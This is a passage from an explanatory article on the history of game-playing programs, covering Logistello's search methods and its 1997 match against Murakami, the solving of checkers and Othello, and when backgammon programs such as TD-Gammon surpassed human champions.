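2. Past comparisons show that eight-ply scores differ from four-ply scores with a standard deviation of 4 discs and no tendency to be higher or lower.
3. To beat +2, the eight-ply score would have to be more than 8 discs above the four-ply score, which is two standard deviations.
4. If the differences follow a normal curve, this happens about 2 per cent of the time, so Logistello skips the eight-ply search.

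If the four-ply search had given −1, the deeper score would have needed to be only 3 discs higher. The chance of that is about 23 per cent, which is too high to ignore, so the program would have searched the move fully.

ProbCut occasionally discards the best move, but the time it saves lets the program search the remaining lines more deeply. In games with 30 minutes a side, Logistello searched 10 to 15 plies ahead along every line that alpha-beta search could not rule out, and 18 to 23 plies along the lines that survived ProbCut. A 1996 version, Multi-ProbCut, made the shallow checks at several depths.

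### An opening book that learned

Logistello's opening book contained about 23,000 games, many of which the program had played against itself, and the program updated the book automatically. For positions in these games, the book also stored a score for the best untried move.

If a stored line ended in a 4-disc loss and the best untried move along the way had a score of −1, Logistello would choose the untried move next time and add the result of the new game to its book. Jay Scott describes the method in his guide to the program, *Logistello*, as a search for promising departures from lines that had lost before. Several computers worked on the book all day.

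Buro left the opening choices to the program because he was, according to *Frequently asked questions about the match*, "a lousy Othello player."

### The match against Takeshi Murakami

In 1993 Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, wrote in the magazine *Byte* that human Othello players were refusing all challenges from computers for fear of losing. Takeshi Murakami, a Tokyo English teacher and one of Japan's leading players, felt insulted. Murakami (2000), in *Othello*, recalls writing to Berliner to accept any challenge, but the match they planned fell through because they lacked sponsors and Berliner's wife was ill. Buro approached him about a match in 1995. Murakami then won the 1996 world championship, which made the match much more interesting to the institute and the press.

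Murakami and Logistello played in Princeton from 4 to 7 August 1997. Each side had two hours per game, four times what was usual in the computer tournaments of 1981. Murakami played on an ordinary board, and, under the *Match Rules*, Buro or a substitute made the program's moves. Logistello ran on a PC with a 233 MHz Pentium Pro processor. On a slightly slower machine, it examined about 160,000 positions a second in the middle of the game, compared with more than 200 million for Deep Blue. Murakami could study hundreds of Logistello's games beforehand, and Buro had published the program's methods.

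Althoefer (1997), in *Othello man machine match*, posted the scores:

| Game | Murakami's colour | Murakami | Logistello |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 16 | 48 |
| 2 | White | 16 | 48 |
| 3 | Black | 26 | 38 |
| 4 | White | 9 | 55 |
| 5 | Black | 26 | 38 |
| 6 | White | 27 | 37 |

Murakami had studied Logistello's games and thought he had little chance of winning the match, though he hoped to win one game. He wrote that no person had ever beaten him as completely as Logistello did in game 4. The closest game was game 6, which he lost by ten discs.

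In Game 5, after Murakami played the 35th move, 25 squares were still empty. Logistello searched for about three minutes and found a move that guaranteed at least a 34–30 win. Murakami knew only that he seemed to be a little behind. He writes that he was looking 10 to 15 plies ahead along several lines, which he considers about the human limit, while Logistello searched every line to 14 plies and promising ones to 22.

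People find this kind of reading especially hard in Othello because one move can flip up to 18 discs. Murakami describes a game from the 1996 world championship in which David Shaman, the 1993 champion, had four possible moves with five squares left empty. One move won, two drew and one lost. Shaman thought for several minutes and chose a drawing move, and Murakami says that most experienced players, himself included, would have done the same.

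Buro concluded that no human player could still match the best programs. Murakami said he had played his best and would have lost even if he had been ten times stronger.

### Were programs stronger before 1997?

Logistello's six wins over Murakami are hard to explain by luck, even though six games are a small sample. If the two had been equal, Murakami would have had a 1 in 64 chance of losing all six, ignoring draws. On 31 July, days before the match, Logistello had also beaten Tetsuya Nakajima, who had just won the Japanese Meijin title, by 39–25 and 35–29 (*Tetsuya Nakajima vs. Logistello* (1997)). A program with a true winning rate under about 69 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of winning all eight games. Murakami was also a strong champion, and he won the world title again in 1998.

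The match showed that programs were ahead of people, and they had probably overtaken them some time earlier. Scott wrote in Althoefer's thread that it would have been surprising if Murakami had won even one game. He thought the top programs were as far ahead of the best people as Kasparov was ahead of a player rated 2000. Nobody had measured that gap, but Logistello probably would not have won 6–0 if it had only just caught up.

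A rival program, Hannibal, finished first in four tournaments in 1996 and 1997 in which Logistello also played, according to Buro's *Tournament Results*. So if programs had passed the world champion by August 1997, at least two probably had.

Evidence that programs overtook the champions before 1997 is thin because champions seldom played them. Cerf was the reigning champion when he gave his opinion in 1981, but he based it on the programs' games against each other. The human game was also only a few years old then. Rosenbloom knew of just one book on it in English and thought its advice more misleading than helpful, so the champions of 1980 were easier to match than those of 1997. BILL's win over Rose suggests a date around 1990, but in 1994 a human player, Colin Springer, tied with Logistello for second place in a short online tournament, with four points out of five.

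Until the Princeton match, players disagreed about whether programs were better than people. Althoefer reports that several strong players still claimed people were better if the conditions were fair and money was at stake. The match had fair conditions and a $4,000 prize.

The best Othello programs probably passed the best human players between about 1990 and 1996, but people could not be sure until 1997, the first year with direct evidence.

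Logistello won all 22 of its games at a computer tournament in October 1997 and retired from regular competition in January 1998. Programs have kept improving and are now far stronger than any human player. The 2023 proof that Othello is a draw with perfect play used one of them, Edax, for its search.

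## What did it take to solve checkers and Othello?

A program can be much stronger than every human player and still lose. Solving a game means proving what happens when neither side makes a mistake. Schaeffer's group did this for checkers in 2007, and Hiroki Takizawa of Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, announced a solution of Othello in 2023. With perfect play, both games end in a draw.

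### Three levels of solution

Researchers distinguish three levels of solution, which Victor Allis set out in his 1994 thesis. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show the differences between them. The larger examples come from *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007), which announced the checkers result.

| Level | What researchers know | In noughts and crosses | A larger example |
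|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The result of perfect play, but not how to achieve it | Perfect play gives a draw | Hex on large boards (the first player wins) |
| Weak | The result, and a strategy that achieves it from the start | One strategy with which X never loses, and another with which O never loses | Go-Moku (five in a row) |
| Strong | The result and the best play from every position that can arise | The same for all 5,478 positions | Awari, an African sowing game |

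Checkers and Othello have been weakly solved, which takes far less work than solving them strongly because the proof can skip most positions. Noughts and crosses, for example, has 255,168 possible games. To prove that X can avoid losing, you need only one good move for X at each turn, checked against every reply, which leaves at most 8 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 384 games. The same proof for O takes at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 945. Together, the two proofs show that the game is a draw using about half a per cent of the possible games. Finding the good moves takes extra work, since a wrong guess means trying another move.

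The search that solved checkers covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one in every five million possible. News reports sometimes missed this. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007) wrongly reported that computers had examined every possible position.

A strategy that never loses is also not always the best one against weak opponents. In noughts and crosses, X can guarantee at least a draw by opening in a corner or in the centre, so a weak solution could use either. Of O's eight possible replies, only the centre is safe after a corner opening, but all four corners are safe after a centre opening. An opponent who replies at random therefore gives X a won position seven times in eight after a corner opening and only four times in eight after a centre opening.

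The same is true of the larger games. The checkers team writes that if one side makes a losing mistake, the proof may not show how to win, and Takizawa does not guarantee that his Othello program will punish a blunder. A player relying only on the proof could draw with Marion Tinsley but might also draw with a beginner. The proof establishes only that a computer need never lose, so the team goes too far in writing that solving checkers would "establish computers as better than all fallible humans."

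### How Schaeffer's team solved checkers

The team solved checkers by working from both ends of the game until the two parts met, because neither storage nor search would have been enough alone. Even with excellent compression, a table of all 5 × 10²⁰ positions would take about 10¹⁸ bytes. On optimistic assumptions, an alpha-beta search from the first move to the last would have to cover about 10²¹ positions.

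The Chinook team worked backward from the end of the game, extending the endgame databases the program had used against Tinsley. They finished the eight-piece databases in 1996, after seven years, and stopped because the rest of the problem was still too hard. When they resumed in 2001, they rebuilt the same databases in a month on faster computers. By 2005 they had the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all, compressed into 237 gigabytes.

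The databases of positions with ten or fewer pieces cover less than one ten-millionth of all checkers positions, but they saved much more work than that fraction suggests. Because captures are compulsory, pieces come off the board quickly and a search soon reaches a position in the databases. Some of the stored positions would also need very deep searches to solve, including one in which the win takes 279 plies.

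Working forward, the team divided the job between a manager program, which kept track of the proof, and solver programs on many computers.

1. The team gave the manager one line of best play from checkers books, leading from the start of the game to a position in the databases.
2. The manager picked out the positions whose results would help the proof most, usually several hundred at a time, and sent them to the solvers.
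3. Each solver first ran Chinook for about 15 seconds, searching 17 to 23 plies ahead. If this did not prove a result, a second program spent up to 100 seconds looking for a proof.
4. The manager added the results to its record and chose the next batch.

The manager chose positions using proof-number search, which estimates how many more positions a proof would need. Suppose a player trying to prove a win has two candidate moves. One leaves the opponent three replies whose results are unknown, and the other leaves only one. The search examines the second move first, because a single result might complete the proof.

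The manager also postponed the most tedious work. *Solving Checkers*, by Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, describes an earlier proof of a single opening, the White Doctor, completed in January 2005. A checker was worth 100 points, and at first the manager treated any score beyond 125 as a certain win or loss. This produced an outline of the proof within a month. The team then raised the limit in small steps until only proven results counted, which took about eight more months. Most of the effort went into positions that experts would have called finished, because a losing side can keep giving away pieces to delay reaching the databases.

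The full proof needed results for only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings. Black moves first and has seven possible moves. To show that Black can draw, the team needed only one of them, 9–13 (from square 9 to square 13), and checked all seven of White's replies. One of those replies also holds Black to a draw.

They then had to find one reply to each of Black's other six first moves that stops Black from winning. For five of these moves, they chose a reply that forced Black to capture, which left only one line to follow. They could also have forced a capture after 12–16, but human analysts thought that reply lost for White, so they chose a quieter one and examined all seven of Black's answers. With the seven openings already counted, this makes 7 + 5 + 7 = 19 openings.

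The manager sent the solvers about 15 million positions. At just under two minutes each, these would have taken one computer roughly 55 years, not counting the work on the databases. The team used an average of 50 computers in the last year, and over 200 processors at the project's peak in 1992. The team said the work ran "almost continuously" from 1989 to 2007, but it stopped for four or five years during that period.

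### How the team checked the proof

An error in an early endgame database could spread to every later one. Boing Boing's *Checkers mathematically solved* (2007) quotes Schaeffer telling *New Scientist* that one error ten years earlier would have made all the later work wrong.

The team found errors. In August 2004 they believed the White Doctor proof was complete, but an inspection showed that an old mistake had removed some positions in which one side was at least seven checkers ahead. They corrected the mistake and finished the proof five months later.

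The databases are the part of the proof with the best independent check. By 2005, Ed Gilbert, who wrote the rival program Kingsrow, had confirmed the results for nine pieces and 30 per cent of those for ten, and was still working on the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues checked the forward search themselves by solving many positions again with a different program. They also compared the White Doctor proof with 428 positions in a standard checkers book and found no disagreements. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because some of the positions were not in the proof and for others the proof gave only a limit, such as "at most a draw".

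*Checkers Is Solved* also argues that a wrong result 40 plies from the start would almost certainly not change the final answer. This is convincing for a single random fault, such as a data transmission error, but less so for a programming bug, which could affect many positions at once. The second solver and Gilbert's work protect better against bugs. The paper went through review at *Science*, and the team put the proof online for others to examine.

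### How Takizawa solved Othello

Endgame databases are little help in Othello because the board fills up instead of emptying. Full boards alone have up to 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) possible arrangements of discs. Takizawa relied on search instead and divided the 60 moves of a game into stretches of 10, 14 and 36.

1. He listed the 2,958,551 different positions that can arise after ten moves, counting rotations and reflections as one and leaving out those where the player to move had to pass. An Othello program, Edax, estimated the result of each, spending 10 seconds on most and longer on close ones.
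2. He chose 2,587 of these positions and predicted a result for each. If all the predictions were right, the game had to be a draw.
3. For each of the 2,587, his program looked 14 moves further, to positions with 36 empty squares, and listed the ones whose results would confirm the prediction.
4. Edax played out each listed position exactly, to the end of the game. When a result differed from the estimate, the program revised its list and Edax solved more positions, until none were left.

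All 2,587 predictions proved correct. Edax had solved 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares, and searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions to do it.

Takuto Yamana, a University of Tsukuba student who writes Othello programs, suggests a reason for the split in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024), an article for Japan's main computing society. Yamana writes that existing programs can solve the last 36 moves exactly, though slowly, and can judge positions ten moves into the game very accurately. They are less reliable in the 14 moves between, so Takizawa's program had to keep correcting its predictions there.

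The French programmer Richard Delorme wrote Edax. According to Yamana's *Egaroucid Technical Explanation*, it still evaluates positions almost exactly as Logistello did. But programs now solve endings much faster. In 1997, Logistello took about three minutes to prove a win with 25 squares empty, while a personal computer can now solve positions with 30 empty squares exactly in about ten seconds or less.

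Takizawa made two changes to Edax, both to help it try the best move first. Before a full search, Edax runs a series of shallower ones. He made these consider the whole range of possible scores, so that they would find the best move rather than one that was merely good enough. He also made Edax ignore stored results from searches that were much too shallow. The final search only had to distinguish wins, draws and losses, which saved time because Edax didn't have to work out the exact margin of a clear win.

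Takizawa reports that Edax searched about 12 million positions per second per gigahertz on one processor core. At 3 GHz, one core would have needed about 1,300 years to complete the search. As in checkers, he could not skip positions that looked decided. Much of the computing time went to positions where Edax predicted an easy win for one side, and some of these took a long time, perhaps because its evaluations of unusual positions are poor.

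Takizawa's program never loses when it plays from the start of the game. It looks up its moves in a table until 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax to choose them. He admits that this is "just above the criteria" for a weak solution, because Edax still needs a lot of computing for some of the closest positions.

### Has anyone checked the Othello result?

The best outside check came from Delorme. In November 2023, in the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)*, another programmer, John Kominek, asked whether Edax might still have been using shortcuts that could miss the best move. Delorme replied that Edax turns off ProbCut, the shortcut Buro invented for Logistello, when it solves an ending. He then read Takizawa's code and approved it. On 37 test positions, Takizawa's version of Edax searched about 2.94 billion positions and the original searched 2.95 billion.

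This is good evidence that Edax solves endings correctly, but Delorme did not check Takizawa's list of 1.5 billion positions or the results. That month, *Othello. Solved* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, noted that no one had yet refereed the work or verified it independently. Yamana's March 2024 article gave the same warning.

No other group appears to have repeated the calculation since, or published a full check of the results. In *Semi-Strongly Solved*, Takizawa (2024) defined a level of solution between weak and strong, which covers every position that can arise as long as at least one player has made no mistakes. A program with such a solution would exploit every mistake its opponent made. He achieved this for Othello on a 6 × 6 board, where an attempt to list every position for a strong solution ran out of storage after four trillion positions.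 He also described how a solver could save a "proof certificate" for other people to verify. He has not produced a semi-strong solution or a certificate for the full board.

His original data and code are public, so anyone can check part of the work with little computing power. The 1.5 billion positions took an average of about a billion steps each, or roughly half a minute on one core, so one core could solve a random 100,000 of them again in about a month. If all the results matched, the true error rate would very probably be below 3 in 100,000. That would still allow up to 45,000 errors across the whole set, although few would be likely to affect the final result.

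Takizawa's finding that Othello is a draw is probably correct. He ran most of the calculations on computers with memory that detects and corrects errors, and strong players had long expected a draw. But the evidence is weaker than for checkers, where a second programmer had rebuilt a large part of the databases.

### Why Othello took twice as long

Checkers was solved 13 years after Chinook's title in 1994, and Othello 26 years after Logistello's match in 1997. Both dates are debatable as the start of superhuman play. The safer date of 1996 for checkers shortens its gap to 11 years, and if Othello programs passed the best people as early as 1990, the Othello gap was 33 years.

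Size explains much of the difference. Othello has about 20 million times as many positions as checkers, and Takizawa could not shorten the search with endgame databases. Edax searched about 15,000 times as many positions as the checkers solvers, but on the estimates above, it used a little over 20 times as much computer time. This is partly because the checkers solvers spent most of their time reading databases from disk and examined only about 100,000 positions a second, and partly because a processor core of the 2020s is much faster than a computer of 2005.

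Schaeffer's group worked on checkers for most of 18 years. In 2007 they named Othello as the next popular game likely to be solved. Sixteen years later, Takizawa did most of the work on solving it under a company rule that lets employees spend a fifth of their working time on their own projects.

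## When did backgammon programs become better than the best people?

On 15 July 1979 the program BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa, the newly crowned world backgammon champion, by 7 points to 1 in Monte Carlo. Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon, who wrote BKG, went through the games afterwards and concluded that Villa was the better player. Programs took nearly 20 more years to pass the best people. No match ever showed this clearly, so the evidence comes mostly from computers grading the moves that people and programs made.

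### How BKG scored a position

Berliner, who had worked on computer chess, turned to backgammon in 1974 to study evaluation functions in a game where deep search is of little use. His program, BKG, listed the legal plays for its roll, scored the position each one led to, and chose the best.

The first versions of BKG used a weighted sum with fixed weights, which was as limiting as it had been in Samuel's checkers program, so Berliner sorted positions into classes and wrote a separate formula for each. Berliner (1977), in *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon*, reports that this improved play but caused trouble at the boundaries between classes. For example, BKG tended not to release a blockade and run for home in a race it was winning, because the formula for races assigned little value to the blockade.

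Suppose a program values a blockade at 10 in a blocking position and at nothing in a race. Near the boundary between the two, it will accept any damage worth less than 10 to delay the race by a turn, even if the race is inevitable. If the blockade's value instead falls by 0.2 with each small step toward a race, the program gains almost nothing by delaying.

Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, called such jumps blemishes and described a new kind of function without them:

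V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ

Each F is a function of the position's features, such as the danger of being hit. Each A is a multiplier that reflects the general situation, such as the stage of the game or how far ahead the leader is. The multipliers let a feature count for more early in the game than later. They change only slowly from move to move, so the program cannot inflate its score by forcing one of them to an extreme. Berliner illustrated this problem with a program told to minimise suffering, calculated as the intensity of pain times its duration. The program might recommend suicide, because that cuts the duration to zero. One remedy was to hold the duration at its present value while the program compared its options.

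He suspected that blemishes had also held back Samuel's signature tables, which reduced each feature to a few possible values.

BKG 8.0, the last version without the new method, solved 45 per cent of the problems it could attempt in an intermediate textbook, while BKG 9.7 solved 66 per cent. The newer versions took more than 60 per cent of the points against the old one, an edge that Berliner considered extreme for backgammon. They also had 15 to 20 per cent more backgammon knowledge, but he thought this was far too little to account for the improvement. In May 1979, BKG 9.7 won two matches in a tournament for intermediate players and then lost to the eventual winner.

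### What the Villa match proved

BKG won four of the five games in its match against Villa. The match was an exhibition with a $5,000 prize, and Berliner did not consider a 7-point match conclusive. He estimated that a good intermediate player would have about a one in three chance of winning one against a world-class player. Bookmakers in Monte Carlo offered odds of 3 to 2 against BKG, implying at most a 40 per cent chance that it would win.

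BKG had somewhat better dice than Villa. It made at least eight plays that Berliner rated from doubtful to obviously bad, and it wrongly accepted a double in game 3. Berliner found no serious errors in Villa's play, though the experts watching thought Villa should have accepted the double that ended game 2.

Berliner also had BKG choose a move in each of the 80 positions where Villa's move was not forced. BKG chose the same move as Villa in 51 of them. In the other 29, Berliner judged BKG's move clearly better once and clearly worse seven times. He did not think he was a strong enough player to judge the remaining 21.

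BKG may also have benefited from Villa not taking it seriously at first, because the organisers had put it inside a remote-controlled robot that rolled around, spoke and bumped into things. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, later estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against world-class players. Tesauro reports this estimate and places BKG between strong intermediate and weak advanced.

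### From expert games to self-play

Berliner had coded BKG's knowledge by hand. Gerald Tesauro, who later worked at IBM, tried to make programs learn such knowledge from examples. He used neural networks, in which numbers describing the board pass through a layer of "hidden" units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Such a network can value a feature differently depending on the rest of the board.

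Tesauro and Sejnowski (1987), in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, trained networks on positions that a human expert had scored. Tesauro's next program, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games. It used backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the difference between the network's answer and the expert's, then adjusts the weights to reduce that difference. Neurogammon won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad but still played only at a strong intermediate level.

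His next program, TD-Gammon, had no expert answers to learn from. The network chose the moves for both sides, and after each move the program adjusted its weights by this formula:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

- w(t) is the set of weights at step t.
- Y(t) is the network's estimate of the result from the position at step t. TD-Gammon had four such outputs, one each for a normal win and a gammon by either side.
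- α, the learning rate, is a small constant that keeps any one move from changing the weights much.
- ∇Y(k), the gradient, gives the amount by which the estimate for position k would change if each weight rose slightly.
- λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the correction goes to earlier positions. At 0 only the latest estimate changes, and at 1 all the earlier ones share in it equally.

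Take one output, White's chance of winning, and one weight, with invented numbers. The network's estimates for the first three positions are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60. The gradients for this weight are 0.2 at the first position and 0.1 at the second, α is 0.1 and λ is 0.5. After the third position, the weight changes by

0.1 × (0.60 − 0.52) × (0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1) = 0.0016

The weight goes up because raising it would have brought both earlier estimates closer to the latest one. The program adjusts thousands of weights this way at every move.

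When the game ends, the actual result replaces Y(t+1). If White wins after the network put White's chances at 0.93, the last difference is 0.07. Only this last correction comes from outside the network, and over many games it affects the estimates for earlier and earlier positions, back toward the opening. The "TD" in the program's name stands for temporal-difference learning, which grew out of Samuel's method for checkers.

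According to the Wikipedia article *TD-Gammon*, small values of λ worked about equally well, so Tesauro set λ to 0 after 1992, which halved the computation.

Tesauro first gave the network only the number of checkers on each point. It learned to hit opposing checkers, avoid leaving its own exposed and build blocking points in a few thousand games, and learned subtler ideas in tens of thousands. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units played about as well as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features, and the result, TD-Gammon 1.0, was stronger than any earlier program.

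### Why self-play worked in backgammon

TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the difference between a good move and a bad one. Tesauro explains that the program could still choose well because its errors for similar positions were nearly the same. If two moves are really worth +0.12 and +0.10 but the network scores them +0.24 and +0.22, it still picks the better move.

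Errors do not cancel this way when a program has to decide about doubling. A player who declines a double loses one point, while accepting with a winning chance of p is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 points on average. Ignoring gammons and later doubles, the player should therefore accept if p is above 25 per cent. An error of a tenth of a point in estimating the game's value at the original stake is an error of 5 percentage points in p, which can turn a correct decision into a mistake. TD-Gammon also had no practice at doubling, and Tesauro fed its estimates into a doubling formula from the 1970s.

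He thought the dice helped. They kept bringing up new positions, whereas a program that trains against itself in a game without chance may explore only a narrow range and settle on a bad strategy that happens to work against itself. Samuel had met similar problems in checkers. Dice also help bring even random games to an end, and they mean that a small change on the board usually makes only a small change in the chance of winning. In chess, one small change can turn a win into a loss, which is probably harder for a network to learn.

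The network easily learned the simplest rules of thumb, such as "exposed checkers are bad", which need only a fixed weight for each feature. With these alone, it already played better than a typical human beginner. Later it learned how the value of a feature changes during the game. For example, the 7 point (the space seven steps from the end of the track) is valuable for blocking early in the game but becomes a liability once a player's other checkers are home.

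These explanations came after the fact, and Tesauro had not tested them separately. He expected self-play to need some added randomness in games without dice. Programs have since learned Go by self-play with randomness added to their choice of moves, so dice make this kind of learning easier but are not essential.

### TD-Gammon's matches

| Year | Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points a game |
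|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.0 | Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 1992 | 2.0 | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 1993 | 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 1998 | 3.1 | Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 |

TD-Gammon 1.0 had trained on 300,000 games and considered only the positions its own moves led to. Version 2.0 had trained on 800,000 and also considered the opponent's replies to each of the 21 possible rolls. By 1993 the program had trained on 1.5 million games. Robertie played 40 games against it that year and trailed until the last one, when he took the lead. He thought the program was within a few hundredths of a point of the best players, and that it would be the favourite in a long session because it never got tired or careless. In *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, Tesauro (1994)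 also judged it extremely close to the best human players.

The program lost every series in the table, but the samples are too small to rank players who are nearly equal. *TD-Gammon* reports that in one game of the 1998 series the program doubled when it should not have and lost a gammon worth 32 points. Without that game it would have finished 24 points ahead. Tesauro called the double a horrible blunder. By his analysis it lost the program 0.9 points on average, far more than most mistakes do, and probably the match.

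### How rollouts grade a move

A rollout estimates a move's value by having one program play both sides of the resulting position to the end thousands of times, with different dice, and averaging the results. BKG could already do rollouts in 1977, and Berliner used them to improve the program's evaluation.

Rollouts take a lot of computing because good moves are often worth nearly the same. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, first published in 1996, Tesauro and Galperin (2025) put the typical gap at about 0.01 points. They estimated that telling two such moves apart takes at least 10,000 trial games for each, so a decision among 20 legal moves would take 200,000 games. Dropping moves that are clearly worse than the best one, or practically equal to it, cuts this to a few tens of thousands. Each trial game requires 25 to 30 move choices, so the program still has to make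 about a million of them.

They tested rollouts on about 800 positions in which TD-Gammon had already rolled out every legal play. The table gives the average number of points each player lost per move with and without rollouts.

| Player | Own judgement | With rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Simple network, about human beginner level | 0.0665 | 0.0175 |
| Simple network, weak intermediate | 0.040 | 0.0124 |
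| Small TD network, 10 hidden units | 0.0152 | 0.0043 (shortened) |
| TD-Gammon 2.1, no lookahead | 0.0120 | 0.0027 (shortened) |
| TD-Gammon 2.1, looking at replies | 0.0084 | not tested |
| Best people (estimate) | 0.005 to 0.006 | |

By playing out positions against itself, even a weak intermediate network could choose moves about as well as TD-Gammon did without lookahead. This probably works because the network plays both sides equally badly, so its mistakes tend to cancel out.

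The larger networks were too slow to play every trial game to the end, so Tesauro and Galperin stopped those games after 7 or 11 moves and used the network's estimate of the position. On 32 processors of an IBM supercomputer, the faster versions took 9 to 18 seconds a move and lost fewer points than the best people were estimated to lose. Tesauro and Galperin therefore suggested that these versions might be superhuman.

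### A change in how people open

Players number the 24 points by distance from the end of the track. For 30 years, experts who rolled 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to open nearly always used the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, which is called slotting. The opponent often hits the exposed checker, but if it survives, the player can build a strong block there. In 1992, a TD-Gammon rollout favoured splitting, which uses the 1 to move one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23 point. A few leading players tried splitting and won tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

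Tesauro also describes a position from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled a double 4 and made a hitting play that three world-class commentators approved of. TD-Gammon chose the same hit but used the other two 4s to move two back checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. In its rollouts, this play came out nearly a tenth of a point better than Sylvester's.

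The opening is the better evidence that the program's judgement was sound, because people tested it in their own games without having to rely on a program's rollouts. Part of the change was reversed in 2006, when slotting returned for the 2-1 roll, according to *TD-Gammon*.

### The date of superhuman play

The date depends on how far one trusts rollouts as a judge. *TD-Gammon* gives figures from rollouts of the 1993 and 1998 games.

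| Games | Decisions | TD-Gammon's loss per game | Opponent's loss per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993, against Robertie | Moves | 0.163 | 0.188 |
| 1993, against Robertie | Doubling | 0.013 | 0.081 |
| 1998, against Davis | Moves | 0.050 | 0.183 |

By these figures the 1993 program was already ahead of Robertie, mostly because it doubled better. But Tesauro and Galperin's test does not support a date that early. Version 2.1 lost 0.0084 points a move in that test, or about 0.21 over the 25 moves a player makes in a typical game, while their estimate for the best people comes to 0.13 to 0.15. The two results are not strictly comparable, because one uses real games and the other uses a fixed set of positions. The estimate for people may also have been too generous, because Robertie and Davis, both world-class players, each lost more than 0.18 points a game on their moves. Either way, the 1993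 program was too close to the best players to count as reliably stronger.

Version 3.0, from 1995, looked one move further ahead than version 2.1, which Tesauro estimated made it 0.07 to 0.08 points a game better. It won a 25-point match against Neil Kazaross, a leading player. A 1996 system that used shortened rollouts might have been stronger still, but it needed a supercomputer and could not yet use rollouts for doubling.

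The 1998 figures are the strongest evidence. Davis, then a world champion, lost more than three and a half times as many points on his moves as the program did. The difference of 0.133 points a game would have put the program an average of 13 points ahead over 100 games, not counting doubling.

The 1998 comparison may overstate the program's strength because it leaves out doubling, where the program made its worst mistake, and because rollouts may favour a program that evaluates positions like the one doing the grading. Tesauro and Galperin warned about this bias in their test, where TD-Gammon's network had produced the data used to grade it. However, the bias would have to be very large to explain the whole gap in 1998, and people had already found that some of the program's unusual moves won games.

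The best-supported date for superhuman play is therefore 1998, although programs may have reached that level by 1995 or 1996. BKG was already an intermediate player in 1977, so programs took about 20 years to go from intermediate to superhuman play.

### The programs since TD-Gammon

IBM never released TD-Gammon, but the program inspired commercial ones that also used neural networks, beginning with JellyFish in 1994 and Snowie in 1998. GNU Backgammon, which is free, and eXtreme Gammon came later. Their designers mostly tested them against each other, because people were no longer a useful comparison.

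In 2005 Michael Depreli, a backgammon player, compared programs using 500 games between Snowie and GNU Backgammon. He collected the 626 positions where the programs disagreed about a move or a double, and rolled them out with Snowie to judge which program had chosen better. These positions were at most 2 or 3 per cent of the decisions in the games, so by then the programs nearly always agreed. The method cannot find positions where every program makes the same mistake, and it used Snowie to judge Snowie's own moves.

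A smaller test on the eXtreme Gammon website used ten positions from a book by Mike Corbett. eXtreme Gammon did better than Snowie on nine of them, and GNU Backgammon did better than Snowie on six. Corbett had picked positions that Snowie got wrong, so, as the site acknowledges, the test can compare only the other two programs, though ten positions are very few even for that.

Computer evaluations of plays have also changed. *Snowie 4*, an article about that version of the program, compares the program's evaluations with earlier commentary on a 2001 doubles final. In one position, an earlier rollout had rated the play 24/22, 6/5 as 0.034 points worse than the best play, but Snowie 4 ranked it first by about 0.002 points. Differences this small can decide whether a player's move counts as a mistake.

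Players now use these programs mainly to grade their own play. The GNU Backgammon manual lists automatic commentary on whole matches, and rollouts that look ahead and correct for some of the luck in the dice. In *Mistake, errors and statistics*, the online player lassehjorthmadsen (2024) analyzed 39,690 positions from 343 matches against 280 opponents. GNU Backgammon had found mistakes by the player or an opponent in 9,460 of them, nearly a quarter.

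The programs still have weak spots. Kit Woolsey, one of the game's leading analysts, thought TD-Gammon judged complicated positions far better than he did, but that he had a definite advantage in a few technical ones, such as bringing the last checkers home past an opponent who holds a point there. People can calculate the chances that a network has to estimate in these positions. An online guide, *the neural net backgammon programs*, describes the same weakness in later programs, but it relies on Woolsey's findings, so it is not an independent opinion. Tesauro expected deeper lookahead to remove many of these errors, and later programs do look further ahead.

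Long backgames are harder to fix. In a backgame, a player who is far behind in the race holds points in the opponent's home area and waits for a late chance to hit. These positions are uncommon in ordinary games, so a network gets little practice at them in self-play. They can also take many more moves to finish, so errors in a rollout have more time to build up. In March 2003 Depreli used all the leading programs to roll out a backgame in which one side had 203 steps left to travel and the other had 69. Albert (2003), who passed the results on to a mailing list, was impressed by how precise GNU Backgammon's rollouts were even without lookahead. But precise rollouts can still be wrong if the program misplays the position in every trial, and there is no stronger player to check them.

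## How did Scrabble programs pass the tournament experts?

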